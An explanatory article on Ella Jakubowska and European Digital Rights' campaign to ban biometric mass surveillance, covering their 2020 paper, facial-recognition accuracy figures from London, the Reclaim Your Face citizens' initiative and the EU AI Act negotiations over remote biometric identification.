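# Ella Jakubowska and European Digital Rights on biometric surveillance and the EU AI Act

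## The case for banning biometric mass surveillance, 2019–2020

Biometric data are data that can identify a person by their body or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprints or way of walking. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, has campaigned since 2020 for the European Union to ban what it calls biometric mass surveillance, the use of such data to watch people in an untargeted or arbitrarily targeted way. The network had 44 member organisations when the campaign began.

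Ella Jakubowska led EDRi's advocacy on facial recognition. She had held several jobs at an engineering and technology company, then studied for a master's degree in human rights before joining EDRi. She was an intern there when she began writing on the subject in late 2019, became policy and campaigns officer in 2020, and was senior policy adviser by December 2023. EDRi (2024) announced her appointment as head of policy on 27 February 2024, a post she still held in April 2026.

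### Faces, templates and the law in force

A facial recognition system converts an image of a face into a template, a set of numbers representing the face's features. The software compares two templates and returns a similarity score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more wanted people, and a lower one does the reverse. At any threshold, a match does not establish who somebody is. Jakubowska made this point in EDRi's *Facial recognition and fundamental rights 101*, a post of December 2019, citing the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), which had pointed out that such software produces probabilities, not certainties.

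A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face, or a passport gate, compares the person in front of it with the stored template of the person they claim to be. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. A police camera in a shopping street has no claimed identity to check, so it compares each passer-by with a police watchlist of wanted or missing people. Every extra name on the list adds another chance of a false match. This is identification, or one-to-many matching. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide for lawmakers, calls the street camera many-to-many, because it scans everyone in view even if the police want only one of them. EDRi treats live scans and scans of recorded footage alike, a position that later became a dispute in the negotiation of the EU's AI Act.

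EU law already restricted the use of biometric data in 2019. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, in principle, the processing of biometric data to identify a person uniquely, with exceptions that include explicit consent and substantial public interest. Police work falls under a separate 2016 law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 10 lets police process biometric data only where strictly necessary, with safeguards, and normally only where EU or national law authorises it. Consent is not a legal basis under the directive. EDRi acknowledged in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that Article 10 does not expressly prohibit police from processing biometric data. It added that it knew of no European data protection authority that had ever authorised live identification by police.

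It was an open question whether any camera system in a public place could meet the standard. FRA's *Facial recognition technology* (2019) found few examples of police in the EU using live facial recognition, but several forces were already testing it. EDRi counted more broadly, including schools, local councils and non-EU countries such as Serbia and the UK, and found that at least 15 European countries had experimented with the technology.

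### The argument of the May 2020 paper

EDRi published *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* on 13 May 2020. Jakubowska was the lead author, and Diego Naranjo, then head of policy, was the co-lead. Because 28 organisations took part in the consultation for the paper, its argument is the network's as well as theirs. Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) argue that biometric processing which leads to mass surveillance in public spaces is incompatible with EU fundamental rights, whatever its purpose and whoever runs it.

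The case for a ban depends almost entirely on the word "mass". European Digital Rights (EDRi) takes from the Council of Europe the idea that surveillance is mass surveillance when it is not aimed at a specific individual, and from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) the idea that untargeted surveillance starts without prior suspicion. If police use a camera to look for one suspect in a square, they may have excellent grounds for seeking that person, but the camera has to scan every face there, including those of people they have no grounds to suspect. On this reasoning, a short watchlist does not make the search targeted. The technique matters little, because a room full of officers going through footage would have the same effect on rights, though machine learning makes the work cheap enough to do everywhere.

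The paper's definition is imprecise at its edges, and it would be hard to draft a statute from it. The proposed ban covers processing with even the "potential effect" of establishing mass surveillance. The paper also includes iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial of automated lie detection for travellers, while admitting that the trial did not scan passers-by indiscriminately. EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance*, a later two-page explainer, gives a tighter definition: large-scale processing that is indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted, and that the people in the space neither control nor know of.

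Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any measure that limits a right to have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and respect the essence of the right. Jakubowska and Naranjo say that untargeted biometric processing fails the necessity test because it is never the least intrusive option. Their fullest example is a lycée in Marseille, where the regional authority wanted facial recognition at the entrance. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, objected that identity badges would be enough, and a court in Marseille also ruled against the scheme. Pupils also have little freedom to refuse such systems. At a Polish school that used fingerprints at lunch, those who opted out had to wait until about 600 others had eaten.

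The school gate is a good example but an easy one, because badges work when the people entering want to be recognised. Someone wanted for rape does not want to be recognised, and the paper does not examine at the same length what less intrusive method could find that person in a crowd. For such cases, it argues instead that biometric mass surveillance destroys the essence of the right to privacy, so no purpose could justify it.

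That argument draws an analogy with two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Jakubowska and Naranjo write that mass collection of biometric data "undoubtedly" does the same. But *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), which they also cite, concerned blanket retention of records of who had contacted whom. The court struck down that law as disproportionate but found the essence of privacy intact because the contents of the messages were not retained. The paper notes this in a footnote. The argument therefore depends on whether a face read in the street is more like the content of a message or an entry in a phone log. If it is like content, mass collection cannot be justified, but if it is like a log entry, a court has to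 consider how many people are watched, for how long and in pursuit of whom, and some deployments might pass. The paper makes its essence claim most firmly about constant, real-time surveillance of everybody, which is much broader than the use of a police van in a high street for an afternoon.

The harms the paper describes do not depend on settling that point. People who expect cameras to recognise them lose their anonymity in public, and may stay away from a march, a union meeting or a religious service. The paper relies here on the German Constitutional Court's 1983 census judgment, in which the court reasoned that people who think the state records their attendance at a meeting may decide not to go. The paper does not back this reasoning with measurements. It also warns that governments find new uses for cameras once they exist, and that ordinary conduct begins to look suspicious under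 constant observation. The CNIL's examples of such conduct were wearing a hood or staring at a phone.

Jakubowska and Naranjo make two separate claims about discrimination. The first is that police already watch some groups more than others, including people of colour, Roma, Muslims, migrants and activists, and will use biometric surveillance on the same groups. The second is that the software makes more mistakes with darker faces. They cite *Gender Shades* (2018) for the second claim, but that study measured how often commercial programs misjudged a person's gender, which is a different task from picking one person out of a list.

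In February 2020 the European Commission had proposed regulating such systems as "high risk", with checks before use, rather than banning them. The paper objects that passers-by cannot meaningfully consent to something they must accept in order to cross a square, that authorities had often skipped impact assessments the law already required, and that data protection regulators lacked money and political backing. Better enforcement would meet some of these objections. The more fundamental objection is that the system scans people nobody suspects, whatever the safeguards. The paper does accept safeguards for targeted uses, but they are demanding: a precise public law, individual suspicion of serious crime, published criteria for the watchlist, independent authorisation, and notice to the people affected. It says the Commission should no more "risk-assess" mass uses than it would torture. This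 comparison assumes that the essence argument has already succeeded, because the ban on torture is absolute and the right to privacy mostly is not.

The paper ends with six demands. Member states should stop all biometric processing that could amount to mass surveillance in public spaces, disclose what processing they were carrying out or planning, and drop any law that would permit it. The Commission should stop funding it, including through the Horizon 2020 research programme, review existing EU laws on biometrics, and bring about an "immediate and indefinite ban" through legislation or, if necessary, by taking governments to court.

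It is somewhat awkward to call a practice already illegal and then ask for a law against it. The paper gives a practical reason, which is that countries applied the existing rules unevenly and regulators were always catching up with systems already in place. That is fair but incomplete. A directive that permits strictly necessary processing also allows governments to claim that theirs is strictly necessary, which an explicit ban would have prevented. EDRi's *Ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2020), the post that launched the paper, made the case in terms of consumer protection, saying that the EU would not let an unproven drug or a dangerous toy onto the market. The demand later became the subject of an official EU citizens' initiative.

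### Errors and principle

The case for a ban includes two objections that public debate tends to merge, that the machines make mistakes about people and that they should not be scanning people at all. Jakubowska was clear from the start that the second mattered more to her. Accuracy, she wrote in EDRi's 2019 post, "is not the crux", and the 2020 paper says of biometric mass surveillance that "if it is 100% accurate, it can be even worse".

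A hypothetical example shows how the objections can be separated. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera in a day and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 80% of those 10, it raises 8 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the other 49,990 people, it raises about 50 false alerts, and most of the people officers approach will not be on the watchlist. With a false-alert rate of 1 in 50,000, it raises only about one false alert.

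| System | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Unlisted people scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alert rate of 1 in 1,000 | 8 | about 50 | about 14% | 49,990 |
| False-alert rate of 1 in 50,000 | 8 | about 1 | about 89% | 49,990 |
| No errors of any kind | 10 | 0 | 100% | 49,990 |

The objection about errors is strong at the top of the table and has no force at the bottom. The objection of principle rests on the last column, which is the same in every row. Similarly, some discrimination depends on errors and some does not. Unequal error rates matter less as errors become rare, but a decision to put cameras in one neighbourhood and not another, or to fill the watchlist with one kind of offender, works more efficiently with a better system.

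The example also shows why the two sides quote such different accuracy figures. In the top row, the system treats 99.9% of unlisted people correctly, yet 86% of its alerts are wrong. In 2019, Jakubowska described an airport system that supposedly spots terrorists and could count as 99% accurate without catching one. With 10 wanted people among 50,000, a camera that never raised an alert would classify 99.98% of passers-by correctly.

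### The London evidence, then and now

EDRi wrote in its 2024 guide that live facial recognition in London was "accurate only about 19% of the time". The UK is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its police, but the Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used the technology in public for years and publishes counts. The 19% comes from *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). Fussey and Murray, two academics with outside research funding, observed the last six of the ten trial deployments that the Met ran between 2016 and 2019. Researchers sat in the control rooms, joined officers on the street and read the planning documents.

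Over the six trials, the system produced 42 matches that could be analysed. Officers looked at the images and rejected 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 they stopped showed that 14 were the wrong person and 8 were the right one, so 19% of the 42 matches were confirmed as correct.

That figure is the share of alerts that somebody confirmed as correct. It does not measure the share of all faces the system handled correctly, and it counts the four people who got away as errors, though nobody knows whether they were. Among the people officers stopped, 36% were the right person. This is still a poor result, since officers stopped more innocent people than wanted ones. Fussey and Murray also had criticisms that do not depend on the algorithm: officers tended to intervene by default, watchlists were out of date, and the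 legal basis was so thin that a court might well have found the trials unlawful. The Met had declined to use its right of reply before publication, but Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that it attacked the findings afterwards.

The 19% figure is badly out of date for the Met's current system. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces and recorded 10 false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, well below the better rate in the invented example. The same deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at least 99% of alerts were correct. None of the 10 false alerts led to an arrest; officers did not stop four of the people and spoke briefly to the other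 six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. In Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, Sussex Police claim that scanning 180,000 faces produced 61 alerts, all correct.

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved Black people. The force calls the sample very small and says the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more out of 10 would come up by chance about one time in 18. If a fifth were, it would happen less than once in 10,000. Eight people in three million is a small number, but it gives no reason to think mistakes fall evenly across racial groups.

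All of these are the forces' own counts, and they measure only part of the system's accuracy. An alert log records the people the system flagged, but not how many wanted people it missed. Measuring those misses requires a controlled test with volunteers whose faces are on the list, as in a Berlin trial that Fussey and Murray mention.

The case that live facial recognition is useful has become much stronger since 2020. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that of the 962 people arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the Met. In most of these arrests, then, a court or an investigator had already decided that the person should be found. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the arrests concerned violence against women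 and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation, and that of the 1,400 or so people arrested through the technology by October 2025, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. By 2026 the total number of arrests had passed 2,100. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that it was removing "thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders" from the streets. A police officer would add that someone who triggers no alert loses a fraction of a second of privacy, while the victim of a man who has evaded arrest for years also has a claim on the state.

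In Croydon, south London, the Met ran a six-month pilot from October 2025 that led to about 170 arrests, or one for every 35 minutes of operation. One was of a woman wanted for more than 20 years. The Met credits the cameras with a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier and a 21% fall in offences of violence against women and girls, according to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*. The arrests are solid evidence, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence because a before-and-after comparison in one town centre cannot separate the effect of the cameras from everything else that changed that year.

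Results also vary widely with place and watchlist. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

The police have largely answered the objection about errors, at least for false alerts in London, and have made the paper's claim about necessity harder to defend in its absolute form. Anyone who considers scanning an unsuspected person a slight intrusion will find the Met's figures persuasive. On the same figures, the force scanned more than 3,000 people for each arrest, and for EDRi, scanning those people is the problem. The arrests also don't settle who authorised the system or where it goes. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, argued in a February 2026 report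 that the Met still lacked clear legal authority and that the technology affected Black and brown communities most, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). The Croydon pilot also bears on the 2020 warning about infrastructure. Earlier deployments used vans that left at the end of a shift, but in Croydon the Met fixed the cameras to lampposts and other existing structures, as UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reported.

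## The Reclaim Your Face campaign, 2020–2022

In November 2020, EDRi and its partners took their demand for a ban to the public under the name Reclaim Your Face. Twelve groups launched the campaign with an unofficial petition, according to *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC. The early work was mostly local. EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) describes how member groups investigated biometric systems in their own countries, wrote to mayors, prompted data protection investigations and worked with journalists. The next phase was to combine these efforts into one EU-wide demand through a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), an official EU petition.

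### What the initiative asked for

The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. EDRi was pleased, because politicians and analysts had said that such a ban lay outside the EU's powers. Wahl (2021), in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*, points out that registration meant only that the initiative was legally admissible, and that the Commission had not yet analysed its substance.

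The organisers of a European Citizens' Initiative normally have 12 months to collect one million signatures from EU citizens, with a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. If they succeed, the Commission must meet them and explain within six months what it will do and why. The European Parliament may also hold a debate. The Commission does not have to propose a law. It declined to do so after one successful initiative, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the organisers' appeal. EDRi's *Who, What, Why?*, a guide for supporters, called the process "legally binding on the European Commission", but only the duty to respond is binding.

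In Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021), signatories asked the Commission to propose a legal act, building on the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, so that EU law "explicitly and specifically prohibits biometric mass surveillance". The ban would cover indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses by public and private bodies, including trials. In an annex, published in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, the organisers specified that the law should prohibit biometric identification, profiling and related data capture in publicly accessible spaces, including online. They also repeated the 2020 paper's demand for an end to EU research funding, and asked that member states submit any use of such technology to their data protection authorities for prior assessment.

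The short text calls for a ban on uses that can lead to "unlawful mass surveillance". This wording is weak because a government that believes its cameras are lawful could agree to it without switching any off. The annex addresses this by treating the listed uses as inherently disproportionate, which was already the most contested step in the 2020 paper. It also identifies the gap that the Law Enforcement Directive leaves for national laws permitting such surveillance.

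### Local cases and a three-country study

The initiative opened for signatures on 17 February 2021. By then the coalition had collected cases, several of which appear in EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together for a future* (2021). The northern Italian city of Como installed facial recognition in a park in 2019 after an offer from the Chinese company Huawei. EDRi says the authorities aimed it at migrants. The city took the system out of service after civil society groups challenged its legality, but the same use then appeared in Turin, according to Statewatch's *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), an open letter from 52 organisations to the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders. Como is probably the campaign's best argument for acting at EU level, because the groups' success there did not prevent the same use in Turin.

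Karlsruhe, in south-west Germany, planned cameras with software that would analyse how passers-by behaved and pick out anything conspicuous. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) reports that the authorities dropped the project in May 2021 after the local branch of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, complained. Such software can work without identifying anyone, so the case shows that the campaign wanted to stop more than facial recognition. In Belgrade, where the interior ministry had installed Huawei cameras, the government drafted a law to legalise biometric video surveillance but withdrew it in September 2021. By then SHARE Foundation, a Serbian group, had been fighting the cameras for two and a half years, since before Reclaim Your Face began. Serbia is outside the EU, so the law that the initiative requested would not have applied there.

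Coalition members had some of their clearest successes under existing laws. Complaints by members and individuals led the Italian and Greek data protection authorities to each fine Clearview AI €20 million in 2022. The company had built a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet. The fines weaken the argument that existing law was useless, but they support the complaint in the letter to Reynders that campaigners were doing the enforcing, one case at a time and after the harm had occurred.

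In July 2021 EDRi published a longer study, *The Rise and Rise of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU*, covering Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. Students at the Edinburgh International Justice Initiative worked with EDRi staff to compare national, EU and international law with how each country used biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Europe heading for ‘open-ended biometric mass surveillance’*. EDRi called the study independent, although it commissioned the work and its own staff took part.

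EDRi's *Depths of biometric mass surveillance in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland* summarises the findings. In Cologne, authorities had deployed facial recognition outside LGBTQ+ venues, places of worship, doctors' surgeries and lawyers' offices. Dutch police had allegedly used financial incentives and manipulative design to get people to share private camera footage for biometric analysis, and public bodies and companies had turned whole cities into "Living Labs" that tracked residents. Polish police had used a facial recognition system, meant to enforce COVID-19 quarantine, to visit people whose quarantine was over. Lotte Houwing, of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, said in EDRi's *Biometric mass surveillance flourishes in Germany and the Netherlands* (2021) that one in 12 Dutch citizens had their face in a police database.

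The Cologne finding is the most serious for the campaign's purposes, because a camera outside a clinic or a mosque can reveal something intimate about everyone who walks in. In the Polish case, officials misused data about known individuals, which is a different kind of abuse. A legal study of selected deployments can show that questionable uses existed, but not how common they were across Europe. EDRi's description of them as "worryingly normalised" in Germany and the Netherlands therefore goes further than the method allows.

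### Jakubowska's role and the campaign's audiences

The initiative's official representatives were Diego Naranjo of EDRi and Riccardo Coluccini of the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group. Jakubowska was one of its public voices. When the Commission registered the initiative, she said in EUbusiness' *EDRi network launches public initiative against biometric mass surveillance* (2021) that the campaign stood for a society in which people could live "without being treated as suspicious for who we are or how we look". At the February opening she placed it in the tradition of the fight for universal suffrage and Poland's Solidarity movement. In July she used the three-country study to argue that the technology reversed the presumption of innocence.

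She also explained the initiative in a video for supporters and wrote about it for the Commission's forum on citizens' initiatives. In May 2021 Lilkov hosted her for *AI and Biometric Mass Surveillance with Ella Jakubowska* (Lilkov, 2021), a podcast episode from the Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party. That December she presented the campaign's progress in *Reclaim Your Face!*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's online congress. The two audiences had little in common politically. Hackers were natural allies of the campaign, while the few members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who later opposed any ban on identifying people in public all came from the European People's Party.

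The coalition changed its argument to suit its audience. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club warned of "Internet-style" tracking in the offline world. For football supporters, the campaign's website published an article about fans as test subjects. It cited the French club FC Metz, which had allegedly tested a system for identifying people banned from its stadium. In February 2021, the French data protection authority ruled the use of facial recognition there unlawful. EDRi's *ECI* told supporters of the initiative that it put people's voices "before corporate greed", but the letter to Reynders six weeks later argued that the EU could protect people's rights and keep its markets competitive, as it had with the GDPR. These arguments are compatible, and using a range of them seems to have helped in Parliament. Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!*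 (2021) lists letters from members of five political groups, from the Left to the far-right Identity and Democracy.

### Signatures

More than half of the initiative's final total of signatures came in the first six weeks. In Statewatch's *MEPs called upon to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2022), an open letter about the AI Act, 53 organisations cited over 70,000 signatures. By then the initiative had less than three months left, even with an extension for the pandemic.

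| Date | Organisations in the coalition | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2020 | 12 | over 5,000, first petition | EPIC |
| 8 January 2021 | 22 | – | EUbusiness |
| 27 January 2021 | over 30 | almost 14,000, first petition | EDRi |
| 17 February 2021 | 39 | ECI opens | EDRi |
| 1 April 2021 | – | over 43,500 | Statewatch |
| 7 July 2021 | over 60 | 56,000 | EDRi |
| 10 May 2022 | – | over 70,000 | Statewatch |
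| 1 August 2022 | 76 | 78,092 | Reclaim Your Face |

Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final count as 78,092 signatures, under 8% of the million required. The Commission therefore had no duty to meet the organisers or to respond. Even Germany, with almost 30,000 signatures, had less than half of the 67,680 it needed to count as one of the seven required countries.

The campaign had handicaps, some self-imposed. It refused on principle to use targeted advertising on social media, which it says all six successful initiatives up to then had used. Signatories had to give an identity number, or an address and date of birth, which was awkward to ask of people worried about their privacy. Only EU citizens could sign, which excluded many of the migrants the campaign wanted to protect. EDRi called that rule unfair. The campaign also had little money. By August 2021 it had declared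 about €47,000 in funding, nearly all from EDRi.

These handicaps do not fully explain the result. The coalition said its 76 organisations represented over half a million supporters, and even if every signature came from them, fewer than one in six signed. The early rush suggests the campaign reached committed supporters quickly and then struggled to find others. EDRi had hoped for "irrefutable evidence" of what Europeans wanted, but 78,092 signatures cannot provide it. The organisers also cited a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in which 83% of Europeans opposed sharing their face data with the authorities, but someone unwilling to hand over a photograph may still want the police to use cameras to look for a rapist.

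### The political effects

Reclaim Your Face nevertheless called its campaign a success, quoting an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, who thought it the "most politically powerful ECI ever". Anonymous praise is weak evidence, and some of the effects campaigners cited can be tied to the campaign much more closely than others.

On 8 March 2021, 116 MEPs wrote to the Commission about its forthcoming law on AI. The letter had a direct link to EDRi, whose *116 MEPs agree* (2021) describes it as a response to an appeal by 62 organisations for "red lines" on AI. But biometric mass surveillance was only one of the appeal's seven concerns, and the MEPs were not endorsing the ECI. Their request was also cautious. According to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*, they asked for "the possibility to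 ban or prohibit" AI applications that violate fundamental rights. The coming proposal also gave them a reason to write regardless of the appeal.

A letter from 40 MEPs on 15 April came much closer to the campaign's demand, asking for a clear ban on biometric surveillance in public. A leaked January draft of the law had alarmed them because it regulated such surveillance without banning it. Rasmus Andresen's *MEP Letter to the Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Biometric Surveillance* (2021) includes the reply from Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who accepted that mass surveillance could have a chilling effect on democracy but defended exceptions for cases such as missing children. The proposal of 21 April did ban live identification by police in principle. The coalition was busiest between the leaked draft and the proposal, so it may well have had some influence, although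 von der Leyen wrote that the leaked draft did not reflect the Commission's final position.

In Portugal, the government proposed a law on video surveillance and facial recognition. The digital rights group D3 led the opposition, EDRi and coalition members wrote to the main parties, and the government later withdrew the proposal. The campaign's account does not explain the withdrawal, and the order of events alone does not show whether the letter was decisive.

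Germany's new government of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats promised in its coalition agreement of November 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public. Germany had the campaign's largest national movement, with more than 16 organisations, but German politicians had their own reasons for the pledge. AlgorithmWatch's *Reclaim Your Face*, an appeal for signatures, cites police experiments at Berlin's Südkreuz station and the surveillance of G20 protesters in Hamburg, both of which predate the campaign. German MEPs from all three governing parties had also already signed the letter of 15 April 2021. The pledge was a commitment between parties, not a statute, and the government that made it collapsed in November 2024.

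Italy's moratorium has lasted longer. In December 2021 the Italian parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places until the end of 2023. Hermes Center's work on Como and its national campaign helped to put the subject on the agenda. In April 2021 the data protection authority had also rejected SARI Real Time, a live facial recognition system acquired by the police. Filippo Sensi of the Democratic Party defended the moratorium in parliament. When the interior minister proposed more cameras for Rome, Milan and Naples in 2023, Biometric Update reported that Sensi was still promising to turn the moratorium into a ban.

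Parliament has since extended the moratorium to 31 December 2027, according to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), an Italian coalition made up largely of groups that had supported Reclaim Your Face. Private businesses such as supermarkets and cinemas may not install facial recognition cameras. Police may use them against crime if the data protection authority approves, and judicial authorities do not need its approval. The moratorium therefore restricts private businesses more than the state, whose surveillance the campaign feared most. Compliance is also doubtful, since IrpiMedia, an investigative news outlet, reports that the authority told the interior ministry in May 2025 that facial recognition cameras at Rome's Olympic Stadium had operated without an adequate legal basis.

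On 4 August 2026 the Italian government approved a decree that would let police identify people in real time, after amending it in response to a warning from the EU, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* explains that police could look for missing people or act on specific threats with a prosecutor's authorisation, for up to 15 days at a time and with one extension. In September 2026 the decree was awaiting publication in the official gazette and was not in force.

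## Negotiating the AI Act's biometric rules, 2021–2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, allows "high-risk" systems on conditions such as testing and human oversight, and leaves most other uses largely unregulated. EDRi wanted the law to ban biometric mass surveillance, but the Commission's draft banned only a small part of it. The draft prohibited police from identifying people at a distance as they passed a camera in a publicly accessible space, a practice called real-time remote biometric identification (RBI). Police could still use it to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. The ban did not cover retrospective RBI, which works from recorded footage, and it did not apply to shops, local councils or anyone else outside law enforcement.

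In the Council, where national governments negotiate, a draft from late 2021 expanded the exceptions by widening the purposes for which police could use live identification and letting other bodies run it on their behalf, according to Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU*. Slovenia, which chaired the talks in 2021, removed the word "remote" as confusing. The word returned in October 2022 after governments realised that the rules would otherwise cover fingerprint readers, as Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reports. The Council settled its position that December, over Germany's dissent.

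### EDRi's amendments and the meaning of "remote"

In May 2022, 53 organisations sent MEPs an open letter, which Article 19 (2022) also published, asking that the Commission's ban apply to both private and public bodies, cover retrospective as well as live identification, and have no exceptions. They also wanted action against emotion recognition, which infers people's feelings from their faces or bodies, and against discriminatory biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups. They argued that the exceptions were so broad that the draft practically provided a legal basis for surveillance that data protection law already prohibited.

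A ban on "remote" identification has to define "remote", and a fixed distance cannot do that. In her January 2023 guide for lawmakers, Jakubowska proposed that identification be considered remote if the equipment can scan several people who have not presented themselves to it, so that some of them might not know they are being scanned.

The guide applies this to an airport. A passenger registers her face on a laptop at home, then walks up to a kiosk that recognises her and lets her through. The kiosk compares her with a database of registered travellers but scans nobody else, so EDRi considers it acceptable if it complies with the GDPR. If the airport instead used ceiling cameras to flag anyone who had not registered, the cameras would have to scan everyone in the hall. EDRi would ban this use, even with a warning notice or advance registration.

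This is a much better basis for a statute than the 2020 paper's ban on anything with the "potential effect" of mass surveillance. It also reassured MEPs that phones and passport gates would not be banned. But the test excludes some uses EDRi dislikes, such as police scanning the fingerprints of migrants they have stopped. The definition in the final law, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended to identify people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance". It would probably classify the kiosk and the ceiling cameras the same way, although it depends on the system's intended purpose, whereas EDRi wanted it to depend on capability.

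### Mr H and the search through old footage

The Commission had treated retrospective RBI as less dangerous than live identification because police have time to check a result before acting on it. Jakubowska challenged this in an April 2023 article with Maryam and Mahmoudi of Amnesty International. *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight* describes the 2019 burglary of a French logistics company. Police ran security footage against a government database of 8 million faces, and the software returned 200 possible suspects. The police picked out a man known as "Mr H" and charged him, though no physical evidence connected him to the crime. The court refused to let his lawyer see how the system had compiled the list, and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

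At most a few of those 200 people can have been burglars, so being on the list was very weak evidence. The police had plenty of time, but that did not help Mr H, because nobody had to show the defence how the software worked. The case is a good answer to the Commission but a weaker argument for EDRi's ban, since disclosure and a requirement for independent evidence would have addressed the problem directly. A ban limited to publicly accessible spaces also might not have stopped the search, because a company's premises are not usually open to the public.

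The article's other argument fits the ban better. Stored footage lets the authorities search weeks or months of people's lives to find out who attended a protest, visited an abortion clinic or met a journalist. When police look for one face in a month of street recordings, they scan everybody who used the street, so EDRi's objection to mass surveillance applies fully. If they compare a burglar's face with a database of photographs, they do not scan any passers-by, and the objection has to be about who is in the database and how police use the result.

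### The case for police exceptions

The European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, led the opposition to a complete ban on live identification. It had already won a concession on recorded footage, which police could search with a court's permission to investigate serious crime. Agence Europe reports that the EPP's new amendments in June 2023 therefore surprised other groups. The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023) reports that the amendments would have let police use live identification to look for missing people, including children, to prevent terrorist attacks and to identify perpetrators of crimes carrying at least three years in prison. Police would have needed judicial approval. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, told The European Conservative that authorities should be able to use the technology in emergencies.

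The EPP proposed a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, under which benefits to society and "particularly children's safety and life" could outweigh the risks of live identification in extraordinary circumstances (Euronews, 2023). Governments reasoned similarly. When the Council announced the eventual deal, it described live identification as being for cases where police strictly needed it, with additional safeguards (Key4biz, *Artificial intelligence act*, 2023).

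This case is strong for a kidnapped child. If her abductor may be taking her through a railway station, scanning every face there for an hour does very little harm to each passenger, and an absolute ban would forbid it even if a judge agreed and nothing else was likely to work in time. The case is weaker for suspects. Someone wanted for drug trafficking may have been at large for years, and finding him immediately is not urgent. Wanted suspects also greatly outnumber kidnapped children, so police would probably use the exception for suspects most.

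EDRi's guide compared any exception, however small, to drilling a hole in a bucket. The comparison does not explain why the passengers' privacy should outweigh the child's safety, unless one already accepts the 2020 paper's essence argument. EDRi's older warning about equipment is a better reply, because a court order can limit a search to one hour but the cameras and software will remain afterward.

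On 14 June 2023, Parliament rejected the EPP's amendments, voting 327 to 233 against the recital, and adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*. Parliament wanted to ban all real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces, whoever ran it. Retrospective RBI would be legal only for police prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation, according to Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (2023).

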